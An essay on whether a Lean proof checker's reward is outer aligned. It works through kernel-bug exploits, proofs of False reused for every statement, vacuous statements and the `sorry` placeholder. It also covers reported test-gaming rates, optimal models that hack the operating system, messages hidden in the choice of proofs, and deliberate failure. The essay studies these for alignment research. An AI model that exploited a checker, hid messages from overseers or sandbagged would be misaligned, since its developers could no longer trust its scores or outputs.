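# Is a proof checker an outer aligned reward? Three definitions compared

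## How a proof checker pays a reward, and what outer alignment asks of it

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof of a formal statement, meaning that both are written in a language precise enough for a machine to read. The main example is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a large community library of mathematics, Mathlib. AI developers use Lean to train language models by rewarding a model for each proof that Lean accepts. This is attractive because human raters and language models acting as judges make mistakes, whereas a proof either follows the rules of the logic or does not. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report a common intuition that Lean benchmarks are "self-verifying", but call it incomplete.

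In AI safety research, a reward is outer aligned if it matches what its designers want. A proof checker's reward may fall short of this because the checker compares a proof with a formal statement and has no access to what a mathematician meant by that statement. The checker is also software, so it may have bugs.

### Training on proofs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. With a proof checker, one round has four steps:

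1. The training program picks a formal statement from the statement set, the collection of statements on which the prover trains.
2. The model writes a candidate proof, or more often a batch of them.
3. The checker runs on each candidate.
4. The program pays 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, then adjusts the model so that the candidates that scored well become more likely.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a prover this way on about 4,500 statements, with a reward they describe as "naturally given by the formal verification system". They kept statements on which the model already had moderate success. Their update rule scores each candidate against the others for the same statement, so the model learns nothing when all the candidates fail or all succeed. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used the same 0-or-1 reward with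 32 candidates for each of 256 statements, or 8,192 verdicts per iteration.

In practice, the verdict is often the main reward but not the only one. Early in training, Ren and colleagues added a penalty for proofs whose structure strayed from the model's written plan. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines the verdict on the whole proof with scores for its individual steps. The puzzle about outer alignment arises even when the verdict is the only reward.

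A policy is the rule by which a model turns an input, here a formal statement, into an output, here a submitted proof. Write R(s, p) for the reward that submission p earns on statement s. The expected reward of a policy π is then

J(π) = E[R(s, p)],

where s ranges over the statement set and p over the policy's outputs on s. Because R is always 1 or 0, J(π) is just the probability that the checker accepts what the policy submits. An optimal policy is a policy that no other policy beats in expected reward. On some statements the checker would accept nothing at all, and there every policy earns 0. On each of the remaining statements, an optimal policy submits something acceptable every time. Usually many policies tie for the top score, since R gives the same 1 to a short proof, a clumsy proof and anything else that the checker lets through.

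### From source text to verdict

Lean's parser turns a submission's source text into a syntax tree, which the elaborator, a large, extensible component, translates into Lean's much simpler core language. Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "finish by arithmetic". The elaborator runs the tactics to produce a proof term, an explicit object in the core language that records the whole proof. The kernel, the small part of the checker that makes the final decision, then checks whether the term follows the rules of the logic. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes these stages in detail.

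In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, just as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the submitted term and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, describes this step.

This division of labour means that nobody has to trust whatever searches for the proof, whether it is a tactic or a language model in training. If a buggy tactic builds a bad term, the kernel should reject it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which an untrusted party produces and a small trusted program checks.

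Proofs may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard: that equivalent propositions are equal, a rule about quotients, and the axiom of choice. A file can declare other axioms, even false ones, and the kernel will accept proofs that use them. A well-designed checker therefore lists the axioms behind each proof and rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than these three.

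The same list also reveals `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx` and compiles the file with a warning. According to Lean's *Axioms*, this axiom "can be used to prove anything". The placeholder has legitimate uses. For example, Ren and colleagues had one model sketch proofs with `sorry` at every gap and a smaller model fill the gaps. But a training program that rewarded every file that compiled would also reward files that contain `sorry`.

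Lean's manual gives stricter advice for hostile submissions, under which it lists unreviewed AI-generated proofs. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, replays the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks whether the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

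### Soundness, and what one proof of False would do

A logic is sound if it proves only true statements, and a checker is sound if it accepts only what a sound logic allows. The usual minimum test is that a checker limited to the three standard axioms never accepts a supposed proof of False, a proposition that by definition has no proof.

The damage would not stop at one theorem. To prove any statement P from a proof of False, one reasons by cases over the ways in which False could have been proved. There are no such ways, so no cases remain, and P follows. Lean's manual shows the inference in two lines, with a false axiom as the starting point:

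```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The list of axioms reveals the trick in this case. But a kernel bug, which makes the kernel accept something the logic does not allow, could allow a proof of False that uses no suspicious axiom. A prover could then reuse that proof for every statement in its training set, true or false, and earn a reward of 1 each time.

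It seems unlikely that the logic itself contains such a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended by any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals" (very large infinite sets), is consistent. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption. However, the proof covers only the abstract rules, so the kernel's C++ code could still implement them incorrectly.

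### Vacuous and misformalized statements

A checker with no bugs at all can still pay for worthless theorems. Take a claim about a natural number that is both below 3 and above 5:

```
theorem toy (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) :
    n = 1000 := by omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, finds that the two hypotheses contradict each other. The conclusion then follows in the same way that 2 = 5 followed from False. The statement is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses cannot all hold, so it is provable but applies to no number. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. The contradiction doesn't make other theorems provable, because applying `toy` requires a number that is both below 3 and above 5.

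Real cases are harder to spot. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, formalized entries from a standard reference work on mathematical functions. For one formula, a language model translated the Lean statement back into English, and a second model judged the translation faithful to the source. A later look at the proof showed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other, so they added a mechanical test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, as it would for the toy theorem, it never depended on the conclusion, and contradictory hypotheses are the most likely cause.

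A hypothesis can also be impossible to satisfy because the mathematics behind it is wrong. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalization, takes results from the literature as hypotheses. If one of them were false as formalized, the main theorems would hold vacuously. The paper calls this the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out.

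Vacuous statements are one kind of misformalized statement, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal theorem. Most misformalized statements are not contradictory. In one example from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the answer to a problem was 129, and the formal version was that there is an n with n > 125 and n = 129. This is true, but it leaves out the condition that made 129 the answer, so a prover needs only to name 129. In the paper's sample of 314 proved statements, 73.6% were correct and non-trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. The second figure is a rough extrapolation from 45 cases that one person read.

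Translation goes wrong in other ways too. *Sage* (2026) describes yes-or-no questions that become "P or not P" in Lean, which a prover can prove in one step without answering the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a formal problem that kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when equality holds. They also point to Lean's arithmetic on natural numbers, where 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can change its meaning. Some of these errors make a statement too easy to prove, while others make it false, in which case a sound checker gives no reward however good the prover is.

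### Three things that "the reward" can mean

People who call the proof checker's reward clean, or flawed, may have different objects in mind.

The implemented checker is the program, runtime and machine that actually give the reward. It includes the kernel, the elaborator, the test for forbidden axioms and the script that turns Lean's output into a 1 or a 0. The ideal checker is an abstract rule that gives the reward if and only if the statement has a proof in the logic and the submission supplies it. The engineers set out to implement this rule, but no machine runs it. Both checkers are meant to reward proofs of the theorem that the mathematician had in mind. A reward defined by that theorem would be given only for proofs of what the informal statement says.

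| Submission | Implemented checker | Ideal checker | Theorem in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof of a faithful statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit of a kernel bug | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid proof of a vacuous or otherwise misformalized statement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Valid proof of a faithful statement, cut off by a time limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bugs in the kernel or the software around it make the implemented checker differ from the ideal checker. An exploit here means a submission that earns the reward through such a bug rather than through a proof. A misformalized statement differs from the intended theorem, and even an ideal checker would accept a proof of it. A prover that proves such a statement has not exploited anything in this sense, because it has proved the statement it was given.

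Lean's manual makes nearly the same distinction, between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. It also lists what a user must still assume after running comparator. The assumptions that the kernel, comparator's own code and its sandbox are correct all concern the first gap, and the assumption that the trusted statement contains no human error concerns the second. The list also includes the soundness of the logic, which is an assumption about the ideal checker itself.

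The two gaps need different fixes. Programmers can fix a bug in a kernel, or run several independent kernels and look for disagreements, as Lean (2026) encourages developers to do. Adding kernels won't catch a misformalized statement, because every kernel will correctly accept a valid proof of it.

### Outer and inner alignment

The distinction comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use "base objective" for the criterion by which training selects among possible models. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected reward. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. For a prover, the base objective is the J(π) defined above, and the intention is presumably a model that proves the theorems people care about. An outer failure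 is thus a fault in the base objective, and it would remain even if training optimized that objective perfectly.

Inner alignment is the separate question of whether a trained model's own goal matches the base objective. The model may itself search for outputs that score well on some goal, and training does not guarantee that the two match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its behavior in the training mazes would not reveal which. A maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would reveal the difference. If a prover collected its reward through a kernel bug, that alone would not show inner misalignment, because exploiting the bug scores perfectly on the base objective.

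The difficulty is therefore in outer alignment. Suppose that a training set contains some false statements and that the kernel has a bug which yields a proof of False. An optimal policy gets a reward of 1 on the false statements, which is possible only by using the bug, while a prover that doesn't use it gets 0. The optimal policy also gets the reward on vacuous statements, though with valid proofs. It would use every bug and every bad statement, and whether the reward still counts as outer aligned depends on what "matches what the designers want" means. The proposed definitions differ over whether to look at the optimal policy, the training distribution or the designer's intent.

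## What a prover that maximized the reward would do: a worked example

In this invented example, a developer trains a prover on 1,000 formal statements. Of these, 700 are provable and faithful to the theorems behind them, 100 are vacuous, and 200 are false because of translation errors. As before, only an accepted proof earns a point, and the program draws every statement equally often. A prover's points out of 1,000 therefore equal 1,000 times its expected reward J(π).

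The share of false statements is plausible. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate competition problems into Lean and found that at least 20% of the statements were incorrect even after filtering. Newer translators presumably do better. Their model also produced vacuous statements, including one about an angle that assumed z² = −1 for every complex number z, which is false for z = 1. The figure of 100 vacuous statements is a guess.

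Now take three provers:

- The **intended prover** proves the 700 faithful statements and flags the other 300 as faulty. A flag earns nothing, so it gets 700 points.
- The **literal prover** proves every statement that has a valid proof, including the vacuous ones. It gets 800 points.
- The **exploiting prover** submits the same exploit for every statement, say a proof of False that a kernel bug lets through. It gets 1,000 points if the bug works and 0 if there is no bug.

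Flagging has some precedent. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that began its sketch for a problem about four primes by writing that the premises were contradictory, because a sum had to be 17, not 190. It then proved the negation. If it negated the whole statement, the statement was false rather than vacuous, since a vacuous statement is true.

### Four cases

Which prover comes out on top depends on what is in the statement set and whether there is a usable bug.

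| Case | Statements | Intended | Literal | Exploiting | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set, no bug | 700 faithful | 700 | 700 | 0 | Intended and literal, which act alike here |
| Clean set, bug | 700 faithful | 700 | 700 | 700 | All three |
| Vacuous statements, no bug | 700 faithful, 100 vacuous | 700 | 800 | 0 | Literal |
| Full set, bug | 700 faithful, 100 vacuous, 200 false | 700 | 800 | 1,000 | Only provers that exploit |

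On the clean set without a bug, the intended prover and the literal prover are both optimal. They submit the same proofs because they differ only on vacuous statements, and the set has none.

Adding a bug to the clean set doesn't raise the top score, since an honest prover already gets every point. A prover that exploits the bug gets the same score, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Which of them training would produce depends on other things, such as which kind of submission the model happens to find first.

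With vacuous statements and no bug, the intended prover loses 100 points by flagging those statements instead of proving them. Both the intended and literal provers would score 700 if they were judged by the theorems the mathematicians had in mind, because neither a flag nor a vacuous proof establishes an intended theorem. A designer who wants to hear about bad statements will prefer the intended prover, but the checker gives the literal prover a higher reward. Adding the 200 false statements here would change no score, because no prover can prove them without a bug.

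On the full set with a bug in the checker, the prover can earn the 200 points for the false statements only through the bug, so every optimal policy exploits the bug on those statements. An optimal policy can still give valid proofs of the 800 provable statements, for a total score of 1,000.

### Ties and strict advantage

The expected reward is an average over statements, and an optimal policy can treat each statement separately, so one can compare provers one statement at a time. For a statement s, let M(s) be the highest reward that any submission can earn, and H(s) the highest reward that a submission without an exploit can earn. The best policy overall then beats the best policy that never exploits by

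E[M(s) − H(s)].

M(s) is never below H(s). Exploitation earns more than honest proof where M(s) is higher and ties with it where the two are equal. On the full set with a bug, M(s) is 1 everywhere and H(s) is 0 on the 200 false statements, so the average gap is 0.2, or 200 points in total. On the clean set with a bug, the gap is zero, so exploitation only ties with honest proof.

How much should a tie worry a designer? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal test. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders:

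J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ score provers by the theorem in mind and J₂ by the checker. On the clean set with a bug, the intended prover gets 700 points under J₁ and the exploiting prover gets 0, while both get 700 under J₂. J₂ ties the two policies rather than reversing their order, so this pair does not make the rewards hackable. This is only slightly reassuring, because a reward that gave every policy the same score would not be hackable either.

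The tie also holds only if the honest prover proves all 700 statements. If it proves 699, the checker's reward ranks it below the exploiting prover, 699 to 700, while the reward for proving the theorem in mind ranks it far above, 699 to 0, so the rewards are hackable. Trained provers usually fail on part of their training set, so this comparison is the relevant one for most of them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are hard to rule out, and that the difficulty depends on which policies are considered. Across all stochastic policies, which may choose their outputs at random, two rewards avoid a reversal only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, there are always less trivial pairs of rewards that avoid a reversal.

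### What changes the result

Suppose the program also gives a reward of 1 for a proof that a statement is false. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, learned from both proofs and disproofs. On the 200 false statements, a disproof now earns as much as the exploit. On the full set, the intended prover rises from 700 to 900 points. The literal prover rises from 800 to 1,000, so the exploiting prover now ties with it instead of outscoring it.

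The literal prover also keeps its 100-point lead over the intended one, because a vacuous statement is true and so has no disproof. Disproofs would also not help with statements that the logic can neither prove nor refute, which the example leaves out.

The developer could try to close the remaining gap by rewarding flags that come with evidence. If every flag earned a point, a prover could collect all 1,000 points by flagging everything. For a vacuous statement, the natural evidence is a proof of False from the statement's own hypotheses. Xin and colleagues used this test as a filter, discarding every statement for which their model found such a proof. A perfect filter would turn the case with vacuous statements into the clean case, but a real one finds only the contradictions that the filtering model can prove, so a stronger prover may later find others and collect the reward for them.

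An optimal policy would never give up a point to use a flag that earns no reward, but offering the flag can greatly change what an actual model does. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks that resemble the 200 false statements. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 5 where the correct answer was 4, and told the models to put the instructions first, so any pass was an exploit. On one set of repair tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. When it could flag a task for a human and stop, the rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models are now old, and the experiment did not train them on this reward, so it is weak evidence about where long training would lead. It does suggest that one shouldn't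 infer a given model's behavior directly from the optimal policy.

A limit on time or proof length can again let the exploiting prover score strictly higher than any honest prover, because some true statements are hard to prove. Suppose 50 of the 700 faithful statements have no valid proof short enough for the program to accept. On the clean set with a bug, an honest prover can then score at most 650, while the exploiting prover still scores 700 as long as the exploit fits within the limit. It probably would, since the proof of False is the same few lines each time.

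Honest proofs can be very long. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let already trained, general-purpose language models work on Lean proofs for benchmarks and open problems until a validator accepted the result or the money ran out. Single accepted attempts took up to 95 hours or ran to as many as 7,124 lines. A training program that needs thousands of verdicts for every update would have to stop most attempts much earlier.

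A length penalty breaks ties between exploits and honest proofs, even where every honest proof fits within the prover's limits. Hubert and colleagues wanted short proofs, so they gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for each tactic, counted along the longest branch of the proof. Under that rule, a proof of 20 sequential tactics scores −20, and a one-tactic exploit, had one been available, would score −1. The exploit would then score strictly higher than an honest proof on nearly every statement, including the faithful ones that an honest prover can easily prove.

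M(s) is a maximum over the submissions that a policy can make, so a bug that no submission can trigger has no effect on the score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the tactic `apply?` report success although no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. A prover that may write any tactic can trigger this bug, but one whose program accepts only a fixed list of tactics that excludes `apply?` cannot, even in an unrepaired version of Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers specify which tactics they allow.

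The surrounding file also matters. The original pipeline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) checked that the target theorem was unchanged but let the prover edit everything around it, including imports and helper definitions. This opened loopholes unrelated to the kernel, which the developers closed by parsing the whole file and inspecting its parts.

Such restrictions can also reduce legitimate performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their models, exploits fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. For a prover, banning a tactic may rule out some valid proofs or make them too long for the limit. H(s) then falls along with M(s), and if the prover can still exploit another bug, the ban may give that exploit a strict advantage it didn't have before.

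Bugs also differ in how many statements they affect. A proof of False can be used to prove all 1,000. If a bug affected only 30 of the false statements, the top score would rise from 800 to 830, and the optimal policy would exploit the bug on those 30 and have no reason to prefer an exploit on the others.

### "Every", "some" and "better than"

There are at least three ways to turn "the reward favors aligned policies" into a test:

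- Every optimal policy is aligned.
- Some optimal policy is aligned.
- Some aligned policy scores higher than every unaligned policy.

Suppose for now that only the intended prover's behavior counts as aligned, and that we judge a policy only by what it does on the statement set. The clean set without a bug passes all three tests. The clean set with a bug passes only the "some optimal policy" test, because the exploiting prover is optimal too. The other two cases fail all three tests because the intended prover isn't optimal in either.

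The "every" and "scores higher" tests must agree, as they do in all four cases. If every optimal policy is aligned, then any of them outscores every unaligned policy. Conversely, if an aligned policy outscores every unaligned one, no unaligned policy can be optimal. The tests can give different answers only when people apply them to different statements, as the definitions in the next sections do. Hubinger's definition covers every optimal policy on any input, while a rival definition compares policies' scores on the training distribution.

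On the 700 statements in the clean set without a bug, the reward passes. But someone may later give the prover a vacuous statement, and if the test covers all possible statements, the literal prover scores higher than the intended prover and the reward fails. The reward can also fail on the 700 statements alone. If the literal prover counts as unaligned because of what it *would* do with a vacuous statement, the reward fails the "scores higher" test because the two provers tie on those 700.

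*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a similarly strict standard. A designer names a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures the set only if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy scores strictly lower. A reward therefore fails if an unacceptable policy ties with the acceptable ones.

Sometimes such a tie is unavoidable. For example, two statements might each have a tidy proof and a sloppy one, and the designer might accept one sloppy proof but not two. If all the acceptable policies tie for the top score, then switching from tidy to sloppy on either statement doesn't lower the score. Switching on both doesn't lower it either, so the unacceptable policy also gets the top score. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure. Their looser standard lets acceptable policies differ in score as long as each beats every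 unacceptable one, and the designer can meet it by giving slightly less reward for the sloppy proof.

All these verdicts assume that the literal prover is unaligned, which is disputable because it used no bug. If it counts as aligned, the case with vacuous statements and no bug passes all three tests instead of failing them. The full set with a bug still fails all three, unless the program also rewards disproofs. The literal prover then ties for the highest reward, so the reward passes the "some optimal policy" test.

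## The optimal-policy definition: every best-scoring model must be aligned

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, proposed a version of the "every optimal policy" test in a 2020 post. In his terms, a loss function is outer aligned at optimum if all the models that perform optimally on it are at least trying to do what we want. (A loss is a score that training pushes down, whereas it pushes a reward up.) More formally, let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and let L(M) be the loss of a model M. The lowest loss that any model can reach is

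ℓ* = min L(M), with M ranging over 𝓜,

and L is outer aligned at optimum if every M in 𝓜 with L(M) = ℓ* is trying to do what we want.

For a prover, the loss can be 1 − J(π), the probability that the checker rejects what the policy submits. The models with the lowest loss are then exactly the optimal policies. The lowest loss can be above zero. For example, if a fifth of the statements are false and the checker has no bug, no policy can have a loss below 0.2.

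In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks less formally whether we would like the model if training gave us one that was trying to optimize the loss.

A commenter on the original post asked why the definition needs the word "trying", since an optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger answered that he wanted to allow for benign failures, such as honest mistakes by a model with the right aim. The word is hard to apply to a prover. The members of 𝓜 are functions, so two provers that submit the same proof for every statement are the same member of 𝓜, even if one proves vacuous statements innocently and the other notices the contradictory hypotheses and doesn't mention them. Anyone applying the definition has to infer the aim from the behavior, which is identical in both cases.

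### Why look at the optimum

Nobody expects a real model to reach the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger cares about that optimum because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure hard. Even if a loss produces good models at today's level of capability, better training will push the loss down to levels where nobody has checked that a low loss still goes with good behavior. If every model with the lowest possible loss is aligned, the relationship at least holds at the extreme.

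Skalse and colleagues cite experiments that illustrate the worry. As training increased a proxy reward, the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

A prover could follow the same course. A weak prover that can't find a bug in the checker's kernel can score only with valid proofs, so the checker's reward looks fine. A stronger one may find the bug, and exploiting it then earns more reward wherever the prover has no valid proof. A guarantee about the optimum would rule this out in the limit, but it would not cover all of the training before that. Hubinger concedes that before the optimum a model may still pursue a proxy for the loss or deceive its trainers.

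He did consider a stronger requirement, that the loss be an exact linear function of the goal, but thought it nearly impossible to meet.

The definition is easiest to use when people can describe the optimum. *An overview of 11 proposals* discusses a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. Hubinger argues that in the limit the model imitates a huge tree of humans consulting one another, and that people can at least reason about what the tree would do. He finds it much harder to describe the limit of schemes in which models maximize rewards learned from human feedback.

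The ideal checker does well by this standard. A model that scores best on it gives a valid proof of every statement that has one. A model that scores best on the implemented checker submits text that the program accepts wherever possible, and nobody knows everything the program accepts.

### Which statements count

In November 2020, Hubinger revised the definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Under the revised definition, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing that people judge bad or dangerous while pursuing its apparent objective without mistakes.

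According to a footnote, the limit means that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, the model must follow the optimal policy for the Markov decision process (the full system of states, actions and rewards) that it actually experiences.

A commenter suggested "could ever encounter" instead, because a model encounters only finitely many data points and could reach optimal loss by memorizing the answers, and a memorized table doesn't seem aligned with anybody's intentions. Hubinger declined the change because it would make the definition depend on a counterfactual, which is harder to pin down. He confirmed that the data include what the model encounters in deployment, after training. He also told John Wentworth, whose own definition covers the whole training process, that he takes the expected reward over the underlying decision process,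 not over the training data.

For a prover, cleaning the training set is therefore not enough. The clean set without a bug passes Hubinger's test only if every statement the prover is ever given, including those mathematicians type in after training, is as clean as the original 700.

Hubinger also admitted that a reward might not be well defined over the whole world, and he thought that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down when it isn't. This is less of a problem for a proof checker than for most rewards, because anyone can run Lean on a new proof, whereas the people who rated a chatbot's answers during training usually don't rate its answers after release.

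*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a post that defends a version of Hubinger's definition, uses the term "mechanistic labelling" for cases where code can verify success, as in chess, and holds that optimal performance is then unambiguous. This is hard to dispute for chess. A proof checker's verdict is also unambiguous, but if the checker has a bug, the verdict may be wrong about whether the proof is valid in the logic.

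### A security hole in the loss

Another commenter on the 2020 post raised this problem, asking whether it is a failure of outer alignment if a model uses a security hole in the hardware or software to hack its own loss. Hubinger said that it is, because he considers the ways a model can hack a loss to be part of the loss's specification. But he would not call a whole training process outer aligned. He used "outer" for the objective, the loss and the environment, and "inner" for the architecture, the optimization procedure and the kinds of model that these tend to produce.

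On this view, a prover's loss comes from the implemented checker, including its bugs. The table applies the definition to the four cases of the worked example, first with the implemented checker, as in Hubinger's answer, and then with the ideal checker. In both, the prover is assumed to receive only statements from the set.

| Case | Implemented checker (Hubinger's answer) | Ideal checker |
|---|---|---|
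| Clean set, no bug | Passes | Passes |
| Clean set, bug | Fails, because the exploiting prover is also optimal | Passes |
| Vacuous statements, no bug | Depends on whether the literal prover is aligned | Depends on whether the literal prover is aligned |
| Full set, bug | Fails, because every optimal prover exploits | Fails, because an optimal prover may do anything on false statements |

The ideal checker fails this definition on the full set. It gives no reward for any submission on the 200 false statements, so a prover loses no reward by submitting attempted exploits there. If that prover also proves the other 800 statements, it is optimal, even though it is hardly trying to do what the designer wants.

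Rewarding disproofs would remove this problem, since an optimal prover would then have to disprove the false statements. Whether the reward is outer aligned would again depend on the literal prover. With the implemented checker, rewarding disproofs would only let honest provers match the score of provers that use the exploit. The reward would still fail this definition, because both kinds of prover would be optimal and every optimal policy must be aligned.

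Hubinger's answer about security holes therefore settles the case of the clean set with a bug, and it makes the failure on the full set much worse. It doesn't settle the case with vacuous statements, but since he allows for benign failures, one could defend the literal prover as taking each statement at face value.

His answer also makes outer alignment depend on the version of Lean. On the clean set, a developer who installs a repaired version makes a misaligned reward aligned without changing the training program. That seems odd if a reward is a statement of a goal, but reasonable if it is the score the software actually gives.

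### The triviality objection

A more basic objection, raised by one commenter, is that the definition excludes every loss function that has an optimal model. For any optimal model M, there is another model M′ that gives the same output on every input but starts each run by hacking the operating system. M′ has the same loss, so it is also optimal, but it is not trying to do what we want. The commenter later added that the argument may fail if the loss depends on more than the output, for example through a regularization term that penalizes some property of the model itself.

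In reply to a related question, Hubinger said he would count every possible channel as part of a model's input and output. On that view, hacking the operating system is an output, so M and M′ are different functions.

This doesn't seem to help a checker that sees only the submitted proof. Write the prover's full output as a pair (p, e), where p is the submission and e is everything else that the prover does, such as writing files or sending network traffic. The checker reads only p, so

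R(s, (p, e)) = R(s, p) for every e.

If a policy is optimal, so is every policy that submits the same proofs but also takes other actions. M and M′ are now different functions, but they still tie for the top score. So even the clean set without a bug fails this definition, and it also fails with the ideal checker.

The developer could make the reward depend on e, perhaps by monitoring the machine and subtracting points for network traffic. A penalty for computing time would also lower M′'s score, because hacking an operating system takes time. But like AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic, it would score a short exploit above a long honest proof.

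The other option is to restrict the class of models. When a commenter asked whether a loss is outer aligned only with respect to some model class, Hubinger agreed and said that his own class of all functions was obviously too large. Suppose the prover runs in a sandbox that lets it output only text. No model in the class can then vary e, so M′ is excluded and the clean set without a bug meets the definition again. This is probably the better answer for a prover, but the verdict then depends on the sandbox as well as the reward. If the sandbox leaks, the reward fails the definition again, even though the checker has not changed.

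### AI trained only on mathematics and science

One proposal that Hubinger evaluates in his overview, "STEM AI", is close to a prover. Developers train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools to inspect its internal computations and make sure they don't concern anything outside its sandbox. The main attraction is that the model wouldn't need to understand people, which should make it worse at tricking them. Hubinger mentions theorem proving as an area where machine learning had already made significant progress.

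He nevertheless thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. In the limit, he expects the best such models to have convergent instrumental goals (subgoals useful for almost any final goal, such as gaining resources) that would put them at odds with humans. He adds that STEM AI might still be aligned overall if the inner alignment techniques prevent such behavior in practice. The sandbox condition alone would not be enough, since a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it.

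Does the argument apply to a prover? A commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* illustrated it with a loss like "do the best possible science", saying that the literally optimal model would take over the world to get computers, robots and laboratories. The post's author accepted this for some systems, especially those that use reinforcement learning and can act in the world, but not for systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

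A prover falls somewhere in between. It learns by reinforcement, but the checker rewards one submission on one statement at a time. The class of all functions also includes a policy that outputs a correct proof of every provable statement, and more computing power would not raise that policy's score. A real prover, however, could use more computing power to find proofs that it now misses. The instrumental argument therefore seems to apply more to strong, imperfect provers than to the optimum. If so, a definition that examines only the optimum could miss the danger that Hubinger has in mind.

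### Could one assume that the checker is sound?

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* disputes Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI on other grounds. It treats the verdict as based on an argument about the universal prior. An ideal predictor using this prior considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives simpler programs more weight. Some of those programs might contain simulated agents that predict correctly for a while to win trust, then give false predictions to gain power. Hubinger's overview actually gives this argument for a neighboring proposal and cites instrumental goals for STEM AI, but the rebuttal is still useful for thinking about provers.

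The post's argument starts from Hubinger's footnote, which defines an optimal model as one that has optimal loss on every data point it encounters. A predictor that gives up accuracy for power does worse on some data point, so it isn't optimal. A model that answers every STEM question correctly has no "wiggle room" to work against us, because changing any answer would make it wrong. If training produces a predictor that behaves well at first and turns against us later, the post counts this as an inner alignment failure.

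The argument is much weaker for proofs than for questions with a single right answer. Suppose the checker accepts two proofs for each of the 700 faithful statements. A prover can choose either proof each time, so there are 2⁷⁰⁰ deterministic optimal policies. A prover could use these choices to encode any 700-bit message, or about 87 characters of plain text. The message would not affect the kernel, but it might affect a person or another program that studied the proofs. This danger is far-fetched, but the post itself accepts that when several answers are optimal, one has to check every combination of them. For a prover, that is hopeless without some general argument.

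The post also notes that prediction may be outer misaligned when a prediction affects the true answer. A model might get the lowest loss by making predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. Mathematics seems safe from this, since no submission can make a false theorem true. A training program could reintroduce the problem, however, if it kept replacing the statements that the prover always solves with harder ones. If the decision process covers the whole run, the policy with the most total reward might sometimes fail on purpose to keep easy statements in the set. Deliberate failure has no such advantage if the program scores each submission only by the checker's verdict on it, as in the worked example.

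Part of the post's repair is to fix certain facts about the environment. For example, an optimal predictor counts as knowing that it is not in a simulation, if that is true. A commenter found this unsatisfying and thought an AI that assumes such a thing would be defective. The author replied that people should choose the most useful definition. A useful one separates designing an idealized training procedure whose optimum is aligned from finding real training that comes close to that optimum.

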